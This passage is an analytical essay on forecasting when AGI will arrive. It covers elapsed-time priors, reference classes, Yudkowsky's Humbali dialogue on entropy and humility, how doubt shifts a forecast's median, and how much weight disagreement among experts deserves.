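The inputs to the prior have changed in opposite directions since 2020. Six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370 in the version that counts calendar years. The combined forecast falls more, because some versions gave AGI a fair chance of arriving in the early 2020s. Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

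That calculation used his forecasts of computation, which has grown much faster than his cautious forecast. In the cautious forecast, the largest training run grows about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. At the fourfold yearly growth that Patel describes, it would have grown about 4,000-fold by 2026. The aggressive forecast is a two-million-fold increase by 2036, which would be reached in 2031 if that pace continued.

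Even so, measuring progress by computation instead of years does not bring the prior close to current forecasts. One of Davidson's most aggressive versions spreads 80% of the probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude of computation, from 10^21 operations to the 10^41 of Cotra's evolution estimate. With computation growing fourfold a year since 2020 and no AGI so far, this version gives each further year at that pace about a 3% chance of success. Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI implies about 11% a year until 2029.

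Any probability above the 4.6% prior has to be justified by evidence about AI abilities. The prior is odds of about 1 to 21, so to reach even odds by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence that is 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To reach Kokotajlo's 76% by January 2037, the evidence has to be about 66 times as likely.

The prior gives about an 83% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. AI that completes half of a set of 12-hour software tasks would be surprising in most of those worlds, so recent progress is evidence against them. But if a forecaster concluded from that progress only that AGI will come this century, and kept the prior's relative probabilities for dates within the century, the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise to about 27%. A higher estimate requires evidence about timing within the century, such as trends in time horizons or coding uplift, and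 is only as reliable as those trends.

The prior is still useful for dates beyond the reach of trend models. If growth in computation and staff slows in the 2030s and AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, a forecaster will need a yearly probability for the following decades. On the calendar clock, Gott's rule gives 1.2% for the next year, and Davidson's central first-trial probability gives 0.26%. Both are probably too low, because AI in 2040 will almost certainly be closer to AGI than the count of failed years suggests, but they still show how thick the late tail can be when there are no trends left to extrapolate.

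## Which reference class should set the starting point?

A forecast based on how many years AI research has gone without producing transformative AI relies mainly on the field's own history. Most outside views compare AI with other things, such as earlier inventions or past forecasts, and the choice of comparison can move the starting estimate of the arrival date by decades.

People came to trust comparisons of this kind through much more modest forecasts, such as how long a project will take. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, describes a team he led in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year he asked the members how much longer they would need, and they all guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40% had never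 finished, and the others had taken between seven and ten years. The expert, whose own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's, rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the team finished eight years later.

If the successful teams' times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, the median for the whole class, failures included, is nine and a half years, and there is no finite 90th percentile. The comparison therefore changes both the centre and the width of the team's forecast. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a paper on infrastructure planning, describes the same two effects. Using a reference class moves the best guess towards the class average and widens the interval to match the spread of the class. Kahneman calls the reference class's near-perfect accuracy in this case a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

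Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people are too optimistic because they build forecasts from their plans and neglect the statistics of the past. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured this optimism in 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days but took 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their own best estimate. Fewer than half met even the date they gave assuming everything went as badly as possible, so their worst case was about a median.

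In a later experiment, 123 students predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer assignment. One group first had to work out what their past record implied for this assignment. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, while students without this prompt predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Using past experience corrected the centre of the forecasts but did not reduce the average size of the error, which was 1.9 days with the prompt and 1.8 without it. The prompted students' predictions were too late as often as they were too early.

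Some of the optimism in business forecasts is also deliberate. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, thinks Lovallo and Kahneman underrate how often people "cook" a forecast to get a venture started. An AI company raising money has a similar motive to name an early date, but an independent forecaster may not. Forecasters therefore can't simply apply a correction measured on construction projects to AI timelines.

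### What is missing for AI

In reference class forecasting, as described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the hardest part is getting good cases with valid data. The method may also miss outcomes that lie outside all historical precedent, according to the same paper. This rarely matters for a railway, but it may matter for transformative AI, which would by definition begin a new era.

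Kahneman's expert knew of several teams that had reached the same stage and then finished or given up, but nobody has finished building AGI. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo quotes someone who says that people must use the outside view for AI takeoff (the rapid rise of AI past human ability) because nobody has ever seen one. He calls this "exactly backwards", since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs.

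### Five looser comparisons

Davidson's list of ambitious technologies that people eventually built has a median of 75 years from start to completion. Counting from the start of AI research in 1956 gives 2031, but that is too early as a median for AI. AI research has already gone on for about 70 years, so only the technologies that took at least that long are still comparable. The list also leaves out failed efforts, and if more than half of such efforts never succeed, the class has no median completion date.

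Earlier inventions give a better idea of the distribution's width. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), notes that people said powered flight and nuclear weapons were 50 years away when they were two years away. Others had predicted that they would arrive decades earlier than they did.

General-purpose technologies, which affect most of the economy, tend to spread slowly. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the personal computer, which most jobs used only about 20 years after it became invaluable for them. He halves this because AI has spread faster than the computer did at the same stage, which gives him a ten-year median for the gap between ability and use. This reference class matters a great deal to a forecast of mass unemployment but hardly at all to a forecast of the Automated Coder, because it moves the date of economic upheaval later without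 changing when AI becomes capable of causing it.

Economic history can support either an early date or a late one, depending on how far back the forecaster looks. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden leap look unlikely. But over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky cites a projection by David Roodman that extends this acceleration and reaches explosive growth (over 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065.

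Like the superexponential curve that titotal criticised, this kind of projection can reach enormous values at a definite date. Karnofsky does not treat it as a main forecast, and he thinks recent steady growth is a good reason to doubt dates before 2036. The economist Robin Hanson works from the same long history but sees separate jumps, with AI following farming and industry. A reference class with two past members can suggest that a third jump is possible, but it gives little evidence of when it would happen.

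Using AI benchmarks as the reference class moves the centre earlier, because AI has passed many recent ones sooner than forecasters expected. Benchmarks are also the only class here with many finished cases. But researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to score and that AI seems close to passing, so this record is a better guide to the next benchmark than to AGI. It should probably get more weight in forecasts of the Automated Coder, which is closer to what benchmarks measure, than in forecasts of a transformed economy.

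### Is AI always thirty years away?

The remaining class consists of past predictions of human-level AI. Charles Platt observed that forecasters always put it about thirty years ahead, a pattern known as Platt's law. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions in 2012 and found a somewhat closer cluster, with more than a third of the predictions putting human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

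Yudkowsky uses the law against Cotra's report, whose median of around 2050 was thirty years away when she wrote it. He sees her method, biological anchors, as the latest in a series. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and expected human-level AI then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Someone later proposed counting the computation that evolution had used, around 10^43 operations.

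In Yudkowsky's view, each new biology-based forecast replaced the previous biological number but kept the underlying mistake. The arrival date depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a reliable graph of available computing power but knew almost nothing about how much AGI would need.

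Yudkowsky expects researchers to find methods that need less compute than the ones Cotra considered, so he thinks her estimated arrival date is more likely to be too late than too early. He also thinks a wide interval wouldn't fix the estimate, because if the number is irrelevant, it shouldn't be the centre of any interval. Similarly, knowing that the brain uses 20 watts doesn't help us predict how much power the first AGI will use.

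Karnofsky, who was joint head of Open Philanthropy when Yudkowsky's essay appeared, replied that the comparison with past forecasts proves little. He doubts that a trend line through them would fit Platt's law closely. Cotra's method doesn't commit anyone to thirty years either, since Karnofsky's own median was 40 years away and some people who had studied the report had medians under 15. He reads the report as a soft upper bound, because by the time one known route to transformative AI is affordable, someone will probably have found that route or a cheaper one. He therefore accepts much of what Yudkowsky says about cheaper methods but still finds the calculation useful.

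Karnofsky also defends Moravec, whose forecast he finds impressive compared with the common view that human-level AI was nowhere close. But that judgment depends on when AI arrives, which is the question in dispute. Moravec's date would be 50 years early if AI arrives at Karnofsky's median of 2060, and 24 years early if it arrives at Alexander's of 2034. Unlike Kahneman's textbook teams, past AI predictions have no final outcomes yet, so they can't supply a distribution of arrival dates.

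Earlier forecasts can still count against a method that gives the same waiting time whenever anyone applies it. The proper test of Cotra's method is to apply it to earlier years and see whether the predicted date stays fixed or keeps moving later. In Yudkowsky's dialogue essay, the speaker for Cotra's side says that her report includes this test, which gave about 2050 each time. Yudkowsky replies that anyone can find a trend that fits the past once they know what happened. This weakens the test, but a method that passes it is still more credible than one that has always given a wait of thirty years.

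The law describes current forecasts poorly in any case. The LEAP experts' median wait is 24 years, Ord's is 12, and Kokotajlo's for expert-level AI was 4. These forecasts may be wrong, but they differ too much to be repetitions of a customary figure.

The history also contains fewer separate failures than people often suppose. Karnofsky cites a review that found excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. A second wave in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The record is closer to one episode of excessive optimism than to a long run of independent errors, so it justifies a smaller correction.

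### How much evidence does an early date need?

Many people feel that such a strange claim needs exceptionally good arguments. Karnofsky suggests that this reaction usually rests on a simple comparison that makes the claim look improbable. The comparison supplies a prior, and the burden of proof is the strength of evidence needed to overcome that prior.

One such comparison is with other centuries. In 2021 Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, partly because AI might soon lead to a stable civilisation across the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that such a civilisation begins within the next 10,000 years, the average century in that period has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Raising that to 15–30% requires evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

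Starting from Davidson's elapsed-time prior, much weaker evidence is enough. The table compares that prior with Karnofsky's own forecast for AI that can automate the work of speeding up science and technology. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many times as likely the evidence must be if such AI arrives by the date as if it doesn't.

| Arrival by | Davidson's central prior | Karnofsky's forecast in 2021 | Strength of evidence needed |
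|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | Just over 10% | 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 times |

The class of all centuries is the worse starting point for a forecast of AI, because it gives centuries without computers the same chance as this one. Karnofsky points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He is right that his own forecast needs only moderately strong evidence, but his argument is less helpful to people who forecast much earlier dates. Kokotajlo gives a 76% chance of AGI by January 2037. Even if he starts from the table's 8%, which is higher than the updated prior for 2036, he needs evidence about 36 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

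In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky argues against waiting for a mature field of experts to agree before acting on these forecasts. He concedes that the discussion is small, homogeneous and insular, but he thinks a consensus might come too late, and that people who always waited for one would never be early to notice anything important. This is a good argument for preparing under uncertainty, but it gives no reason to raise the probability of an early arrival.

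### What people mean by "outside view"

Kokotajlo thinks much of this debate is confused because people use "outside view" to mean different things. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he has heard people use it for extending trends, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He has heard people call Cotra's model both an outside view and an inside view. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class.

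Kokotajlo worries that people give the other methods undeserved trust because they are also called the "outside view". For example, someone might suspect that their friends are biased towards early dates and move their own median five years later "on the outside view". This forecaster has only a feeling about how large the correction should be, whereas the students in the computer experiment could base theirs on a record of their own past assignments. Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of the methods as such, but he wants people to name the one they are using instead of saying "outside view".

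A reviewer of the essay replied that people misuse plenty of useful words, and that asking what someone means would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. The terms do little harm when used that way, provided the forecaster also says which pattern they mean.

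### Prior, mixture or check

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster still has to decide how to use it. Suppose their model of AI progress gives a 70% chance of AGI within ten years and the reference class gives 15%.

They could take a weighted average, or mixture. With a weight of 70% on the model and 30% on the class, the chance is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 15% = 53.5%

The weight on the model should be the probability that its account of AI progress is sound, and the 15% should be the probability the forecaster would give if it weren't.

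Using the reference class as a prior can give a very different answer from averaging. Suppose the class gives a 15% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of 3 to 17, and the model's evidence would move someone from even odds to 70%. That evidence is 2.3 times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't, so it raises the 15% to only 29%. If the forecaster had already taken the reference class into account when arriving at 70%, then 70% is the final answer, and averaging in the 15% would count the class twice.

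The class can also serve as a check for overconfidence. The forecaster compares 70% with 15%, asks what would explain the difference, and changes the forecast only if they find a fault in it. Kahneman's team might have asked what had delayed the other teams and whether anything protected them from the same delays. This check doesn't require the forecaster to choose weights, but it is easy to pass. The students in the experiments tended to blame their own late work on one-off causes, and forecasters can explain away an awkward precedent just as easily.

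For AI, a prior works best when the reference class has real data and the forecaster can say how much the newer evidence favours an early date. A mixture is easier to defend when the doubt is about the whole model, since nobody can list every way it might fail. Kokotajlo objects to people who choose the mixture's weights by intuition and present the result as best practice. He says that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting tournaments, doesn't recommend this and that the tournaments don't support it.

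The weights also have to change over time. The chance of ten years passing without AGI is 30% under the model and 85% under the reference class. If that happens, weights of 70:30 on the model and the class become about 45:55.

Mixing the model with the reference class affects the late tail much more than the centre. Suppose the model has a constant hazard rate, the class follows a curve of the same form as Gott's rule, and each matches its ten-year probability above. The model alone has a median wait of about 6 years and a 90th percentile of 19 years. The 70:30 mixture has a median of about 9 years but a 90th percentile of 113 years, and nearly all of the probability beyond that point comes from the class.

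Alexander's forecast has a tail of this kind, with 25% of his probability on dates after 2045. He gives three reasons for it: a residual worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", a rule of thumb that nothing ever happens, which he admits to overapplying, and a wish to leave room for the outside view. By the outside view he means that some smart people think a very late date is possible. Leaving room for their view is deference, and the rule of thumb is close to what Kokotajlo calls the anti-weirdness heuristic, so neither relies on a reference class.

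The size of the tail is still reasonable. Davidson's central prior gives about a 90% chance that AGI comes after 2045 or never. Someone who put 28% of their weight on that prior, and the rest on a model that gives a 100% chance of arrival by 2045, would also get a 25% tail.

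## Does doubt about your own view push the date later?

Alexander's late tail comes partly from a worry that he is wrong about everything. Many people think such a worry should always move a forecast later, and that anyone with an early median who doesn't move it is arrogant. Yudkowsky met someone with this view who was puzzled, even offended, that Yudkowsky hadn't shifted his own expectations towards Cotra's median of 2050. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gives the argument to a fictional character, Humbali, who sees himself as the champion of humility and good calibration.

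Humbali argues that someone whose median is well before 2050 puts more probability into each of the coming years than Cotra does, so their distribution is more concentrated and has lower entropy. If they might be wrong, in Humbali's view, they should move towards the distribution with the most entropy. That distribution is more spread out, so their median moves later.

Yudkowsky then stops the dialogue and invites his readers to find the flaw. They found several.

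### What entropy measures

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If pᵢ is the probability of arrival in year i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

A probability distribution that puts all its weight on one year has an entropy of zero. An even spread over 8 years has 3 bits of entropy and an even spread over 64 years has 6, so each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely years.

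Humbali is right that an earlier median means lower entropy if the distributions have the same shape. An exponential distribution with a median wait of 10 years has 5.3 bits of entropy, and one with a median of 30 years has 6.9. But people with different medians often have differently shaped distributions. Suppose one forecaster spreads half their probability evenly over the next 5 years and the other half evenly over the 500 years after that, while another spreads theirs evenly over the next 60 years. The first has a median of 5 years and 6.6 bits of entropy, and the second has a median of 30 years and 5.9 bits.

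The first forecaster can also add as much entropy as they like without changing the median. If they spread the later half of their probability over 5,000 years instead of 500, the entropy rises to 8.3 bits and the median stays at 5 years. Advice to increase entropy therefore doesn't determine where the median should be.

Earlier in the dialogue, while discussing how much computation AGI needs, Humbali himself says that an unknown error is equally likely in either direction, so forecasters should widen their intervals and keep the same median. He never explains why doubt about the date should work differently.

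### Equal weight on what?

There is also no single distribution with the most entropy. Two readers who post as davidad and TekhneMakre pointed this out in response to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Entropy measures spread relative to a starting weight for each possible date, which mathematicians call a base measure. For a curve with density p(t) and base measure m(t), the general formula is

H = −∫ p(t) × log₂(p(t) ÷ m(t)) dt

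If the weights in m add up to 1 and nothing else restricts the forecast, H is highest when p equals m, so forecasters who maximise entropy end up with the weights they started with.

Humbali gives every year the same weight. Equal weights make sense for a shuffled deck of cards, because swapping the labels on two cards would leave a player as ignorant as before. Years aren't interchangeable, because if someone reversed the order of the next thousand years, nobody would think the old forecast still applied.

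Giving every year equal weight is also impossible if the wait has no upper limit, because the weights add up to infinity. The forecaster has to choose a longest possible wait, and that choice fixes the median. They could instead give equal weight to every doubling of the wait, so that years 1 to 2 count as much as years 100 to 200. This requires choosing both a shortest and a longest possible wait. The table shows the maximum-entropy distribution under each rule.

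| Waits allowed | Equal weight per year: median | Chance within 10 years | Equal weight per doubling: median | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 years | 500 years | 0.9% | 32 years | 33% |
| 1 to 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 0.1% | 100 years | 25% |
| 1 month to 1,000 years | 500 years | 1% | 9 years | 51% |

A forecaster who claims to know nothing can reach a median of 9 years or 5,000 years, depending on the weighting and limits they choose. To prefer one weighting over another, they need some knowledge of how technologies arrive, so they are no longer arguing from ignorance.

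A constraint can make the answer definite. If the mean wait has to be 20 years and entropy is measured with equal weight on every year, the distribution with the most entropy is an exponential with a median of 13.9 years. Suppose someone's forecast is a log-normal with the same mean and a median of 17.6 years. If they follow Humbali's advice and maximise entropy while keeping the mean, the forecast's entropy rises from 5.2 to 5.8 bits and its median moves almost four years earlier.

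### Doubt leads back to the prior

Yudkowsky's own refutation uses little mathematics. He asks Humbali about a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now. Humans have existed for at least that long without building AGI, so someone might expect the wait to last about as long again, which is Gott's rule with a very early start date. Humbali agrees that this forecast has more entropy than his own. But it gives a probability of about 98% that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali has to admit that this would be overconfident.

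Rafael Harth, another reader, gives the example of an even spread over the next 10,000 years. It has 13.3 bits of entropy, more than twice that of an even spread over 60 years, yet it gives a 99% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2126. Harth concludes that someone who doubts a step of their model should move towards their prior, and that the prior can be centred on any date. If everyone had good reason, before looking at a particular model, to expect AGI in five years, doubts about that model could only bring a later forecast closer to five years.

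Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who posts as So8res, asks where the mistake might be:

- **The forecaster misread some evidence.** They should undo the change they made because of it. If an AI failed a test only because the test was broken, undoing the change moves the date earlier. If it passed because it had seen the answers, the date moves later.
- **They gave some evidence the wrong weight.** The correction depends on which way they erred. If they know that they usually overrate a certain kind of evidence, they can discount it, but making all their probabilities more equal would also discard evidence that they had weighed correctly.
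- **They failed to think of the right explanation.** Soares believes this is by far the most common mistake. The forecaster should widen the distribution to make room for surprises, but can often say something about what the surprises would be like.

Correcting a mistake can even reduce entropy. Someone who believes they saw an object fall upwards becomes very unsure about gravity, then much more certain again when they learn it was a trick.

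AGI could arrive earlier than forecast if researchers find more efficient methods that nobody has modelled, or later if they run into obstacles that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky expects the more efficient methods to matter more, because knowledge of how to build AI accumulates and is rarely lost. His argument could be wrong, but it gives a reason to expect error in a particular direction. That could justify moving a median, whereas "you might be wrong" applies equally to every forecast. As Yudkowsky says, Humbali's question also sounds just as forceful after someone has adjusted for it, so they can't use it to decide when to stop adjusting.

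Humbali changes his position after the 50,000-year example defeats his argument. He now says that a distribution spread over the next century, with a median 30 years away, expresses about as much uncertainty as anyone could have. He considers it overconfident to say that AGI probably will or probably won't arrive within 30 years, as an earlier or later median would imply. He calls his distribution the base rate and says everyone should fall back on it when they doubt their own view.

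But someone could say the same about 10 years or 100. Every median divides the future into two equally likely parts, and no median is neutral. Humbali in effect uses his own opinion as the base measure, so he judges how confident other people are by how far their views are from his. An actual base rate would have to come from a record of similar cases, which he doesn't offer.

### Doubt that is already in the forecast

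Adele Lopez's shorter answer to Yudkowsky's exercise is that a forecaster's probability distribution already expresses uncertainty, so a reminder that they might be wrong gives them no new reason to change it. Yudkowsky similarly says of himself that if he could predict that an argument would change his mind, he would have changed it already.

Whether this defence works depends on what the distribution represents. A simulation's output includes only the doubts its builders put into the inputs, so a forecaster who thinks the whole simulation may be wrong should widen the output distribution. Lifland's 23-year adjustment to his 90th percentile for the Automated Coder already includes that doubt, and someone who widened his forecast again for the same reason would count that doubt twice.

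Lopez's answer describes an ideal forecaster, though. Real people can easily believe they have allowed for error when they haven't, as most of the thesis students did with their worst-case dates. Yudkowsky says he has credible intervals on both sides of a median, but he keeps the median to himself because he thinks naming years is harmful. Without published percentiles, nobody else can judge whether he has left enough room for being wrong.

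### Widening with something held fixed

When a forecaster widens a distribution, the effect on the median depends on what they keep fixed. A log-normal distribution is a clear example because one number, the spread of the logarithm of the wait, controls its width. At a log-scale spread of 0.5, the 80% interval runs from about half the median to about twice the median. At 1.5, it runs from about a seventh of the median to seven times the median, so the upper end is 47 times the lower end. That is roughly as wide as Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder. The table shows the effect of going from the narrow distribution to the wide one.

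| What stays fixed | Median before | Median after | 80% interval before | 80% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, at 75 years | 75 years | 75 years | 40 to 142 years | 11 to 513 years |
| Median, at 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 2.6 to 9.5 years | 0.7 to 34 years |
| Mean, at 20 years | 17.6 years | 6.5 years | 9 to 33 years | 0.9 to 44 years |
| 10th percentile, at 3 years | 5.7 years | 20.5 years | 3 to 11 years | 3 to 140 years |

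Widening the distribution while keeping the median at 75 years raises the chance of AGI within ten years from almost zero to 9%. For someone who expects AGI late in the century, more uncertainty mainly means taking an early arrival more seriously. When the median is kept at 5 years, widening the distribution raises the chance of waiting more than 30 years from almost zero to 12%, and the chance of arrival within one year from almost zero to 14%. The wider distribution has 1.6 bits more entropy in both cases.

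Widening the distribution while keeping the mean at 20 years moves the median 11 years earlier. The wide distribution includes a few extremely long waits, so most of the others must be short to keep the same average. The chance of arrival within ten years rises from 13% to 61%. Forecasters should be careful with this result, since few people have a real reason to believe in a particular mean wait.

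Humbali gets the later date he wants only in the last row. Someone who is confident that AGI won't arrive in the next three years, but much less sure about what happens after that, can add uncertainty only on the late side. The same is true of people who start with a most likely year. If the mode stays fixed at 3 years, the same widening moves the median from about 4 years to 28.

The kind of error also matters. If a forecaster thinks the wait could be some multiple of their estimate, and that twice as long is as likely as half as long, the median stays where it is. If they think in years, an error can move the date equally far in either direction, except that the date can't fall in the past. If a forecaster is sure that AGI is exactly 4 years away, then adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 years, hardly any of the probability falls in the past and the median is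 still about 4 years. With a standard deviation of 10 years, about a third of the probability falls in the past, and removing it and scaling up the rest moves the median to 8.5 years. Very early forecasts therefore have more room to be wrong on the late side, but how much more depends on how the forecaster describes the error.

### Can a distant median be humble?

People also defend late medians as humble. In an online debate in 2022, one writer gave AGI less than a 10% chance by 2070 and told a critic that humility means having a wide distribution. The writer said their own distribution was wide and that its centre, hundreds of years away, was "unrelated to its humility". The critic answered that a distant median means near certainty that AGI isn't coming soon, and called this ridiculously overconfident. The writer replied that the same objection applies to a close median, which means high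 confidence that AGI won't come late.

The centre of a distribution alone doesn't show how confident someone is. A log-normal with a median of 300 years gives a 9% chance of AGI within ten years if its log-scale standard deviation is 2.5, but only 1% if it is 1.5. The wider distribution has an 80% interval of 12 to 7,400 years.

The writer's own numbers are incompatible with such an extreme spread. If "hundreds of years" means 300 and the curve is log-normal, a chance below 10% by 2070 implies a chance below 1% in the first ten years. So the critic was right about this forecast. The writer was making a strong claim about the coming decade, and the forecast's wide late tail didn't weaken it.

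The writer supported this strong claim by listing things that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not do, such as spending longer on harder questions or remembering anything beyond its prompt. They also thought that AI was still unimaginably far behind people at using tools, for example at running some code, looking up the error and fixing it. AI coding tools now do this routinely. The forecast depended on these judgements about AI, so its supposed humility did not protect it when some of them turned out to be wrong.

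Another forum user puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 10,000 and describes a higher probability as more cautious. They resist raising their estimate because they would only be copying other people. But even without copying anyone, doubt about their own reasoning could move their forecast much earlier. If they gave a 1% chance to being badly mistaken, and in that case put AGI by 2032 at 20%, their total would be at least 0.2%, more than twenty times their present figure.

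### When doubt does move the date later

Humbali's conclusion is correct for a forecaster whose prior is later than their model's forecast. Suppose a model gives a log-normal distribution with a median of 10 years and a log-scale spread of 0.5, and the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the model is worthless. If it is, they would fall back on a much wider log-normal, with a spread of 1.5. The table shows the combined forecast for three fallbacks.

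| Median of the fallback | Combined median | Chance within 3 years | Chance of a wait over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback (the model alone) | 10 years | 1% | 1% |
| 5 years | 9.3 years | 10% | 4% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 6% | 7% |
| 40 years | 11.3 years | 2% | 15% |

The same amount of doubt can move the median earlier, later or not at all. With the late fallback, the median moves by little more than a year, but a wait of over 30 years becomes eleven times as likely.

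The median becomes much more sensitive to doubt as the doubt approaches 50%. Davidson's prior gives only about a 17% chance of AGI this century, so as an approximation we can assume the fallback gives no chance of AGI in the next few decades. A median of 10 years then becomes 10.7 years with 10% doubt, 12.4 with 25%, 16 with 40% and 28 with 49%. Beyond 50%, there is no median until the fallback begins to give AGI a chance. Two people who use the same model and prior, but trust the model 55% and 45%, can end up with medians many decades apart.

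Most people with early medians today probably have a later fallback forecast. The elapsed-time prior gives far later dates than any trend model, and the history of ambitious technologies mostly supports later dates too. If someone took Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for expert-level AI as a model's output and gave Davidson's prior a 20% weight, the median would move from 2030 to late 2032. But Kokotajlo's forecast already puts 24% on dates after January 2037, probably in part because he doubts his own model. The adjustment is right only for doubts he hasn't already included.

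The fallback should be what the forecaster would believe if this one model were worthless, given everything else they know. Even if a time-horizon model is flawed, the forecaster still has evidence from the visible progress that Davidson's prior leaves out. A sensible fallback today is therefore earlier than that prior, so the same doubt should move the median less.

davidad accepts that one group should start from Cotra's numbers. Although he defends Yudkowsky's right to ignore them, he thinks that someone with no idea at all of how AGI might come about would "do well to adopt" Open Philanthropy's distribution as a prior. That was reasonable advice in 2021, but spending on computation has since grown faster than Cotra assumed, so even a person with no model of their own would now need an updated version. For someone who does have a model, her distribution is one possible fallback and has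 to compete with others.

A record of past errors is another good reason to move a median. Yudkowsky says he shifts his dates a little later because events have tended to run more slowly than he expected. He didn't move towards 2050 in particular, and Cotra's report didn't influence the shift. The students in the computer-assignment experiment made a similar correction, but their record showed both the direction and the size of their usual error. Yudkowsky has published neither his original dates nor his corrected ones, so his record shows only the direction.

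## Should disagreement among experts widen your distribution?

Forecasters who check their own reasoning will find only the mistakes they can think of. Other people's forecasts can reveal more, because they show what well-informed people concluded from much the same evidence. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that these conclusions differ so much that nobody should hold a narrow distribution. He wants people to stop debating whether timelines are short or long and adopt "broad timelines" instead.

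Ord's first reason is that experts have disagreed for years. Amodei was almost certain of his "country of geniuses" by 2030, while Erdil had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that the people who disagree are very unlikely to see the question more clearly, but if two experts are equally good, each has the better view half the time. The second reason is that the experts come from different fields, and Ord thinks no individual can properly judge all the evidence and rules of thumb that the others bring.

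The second reason is that the experts' own distributions are already broad. When Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast the automation of remote jobs in 2023, their medians were far apart but their curves overlapped a lot. Ord says people "could do a lot worse" than averaging the three.

Ord made the same case in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. By then Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from nine months to 14 years. Ord considers even that interval broad because its upper limit is almost 20 times its lower one, though he puts it at the narrower end of broad distributions.

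Ord's first reason can have a large effect, because even modest respect for another expert's forecast can greatly lengthen the tail of one's own. In a hypothetical example, an early expert has a median wait of 4 years and a late expert has one of 20. Both have log-normal distributions with a log-scale spread of 0.8, so the early expert's 80% interval is 1.4 to 11 years. If the early expert averages in the late forecast, its weight can be no more than about 9% to keep the 90th percentile under 15 years. With a weight of 25%, the 90th percentile is 26 years, although the median moves only from 4 to 5.4.

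### Are the experts peers?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence on a question and are equally good at judging it. In a standard example, two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, neither has an obvious reason to prefer their own answer. Some philosophers conclude that peers should give each other's views as much weight as their own. Others think that whoever reasoned correctly may stand by their answer, but this is hard to apply, since both friends will think they reasoned correctly.

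Unlike the friends, who have a record of past bills, AI forecasters have no track record on the arrival of transformative AI, so nobody can show that two of them are peers or that one is better. Ord's "half the time" is true of two experts picked at random, but a particular pair may be unequal. The researchers in Grace's survey know a lot about AI, but the effect of wording on their answers suggests that many had given little thought to dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked on dates for years, but people can spend years refining a mistaken model.

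The AI Futures forecasters have spent much more time modelling rapid progress than slow progress, and Wiblin worries that their late tails just mean "it could take a lot longer and we don't know". If so, their late percentiles are weak evidence about how long a slow path would take. He also asks whether those tails represent technical obstacles or events such as a war between the US and China, since the two would call for different preparations. Ord doesn't think the forecasters are saying much about war.

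The upper tail of Kokotajlo's distribution seems easy to move. Early in 2026, his 90th percentile for expert-level AI was after 2050. In the interview a few months later, Ord put it at 2040. Ord doesn't say which milestone the newer figure refers to, but if it is the same one, the 90th percentile moved earlier by more than a decade.

It is still unreasonable to ignore the other experts. Ord points out that economists have studied earlier waves of automation and that psychologists have relevant knowledge, so AI researchers can't easily rank these experts' judgement below their own. That is a good reason to give several views substantial weight, but not necessarily equal weight.

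### Copied forecasts and different events

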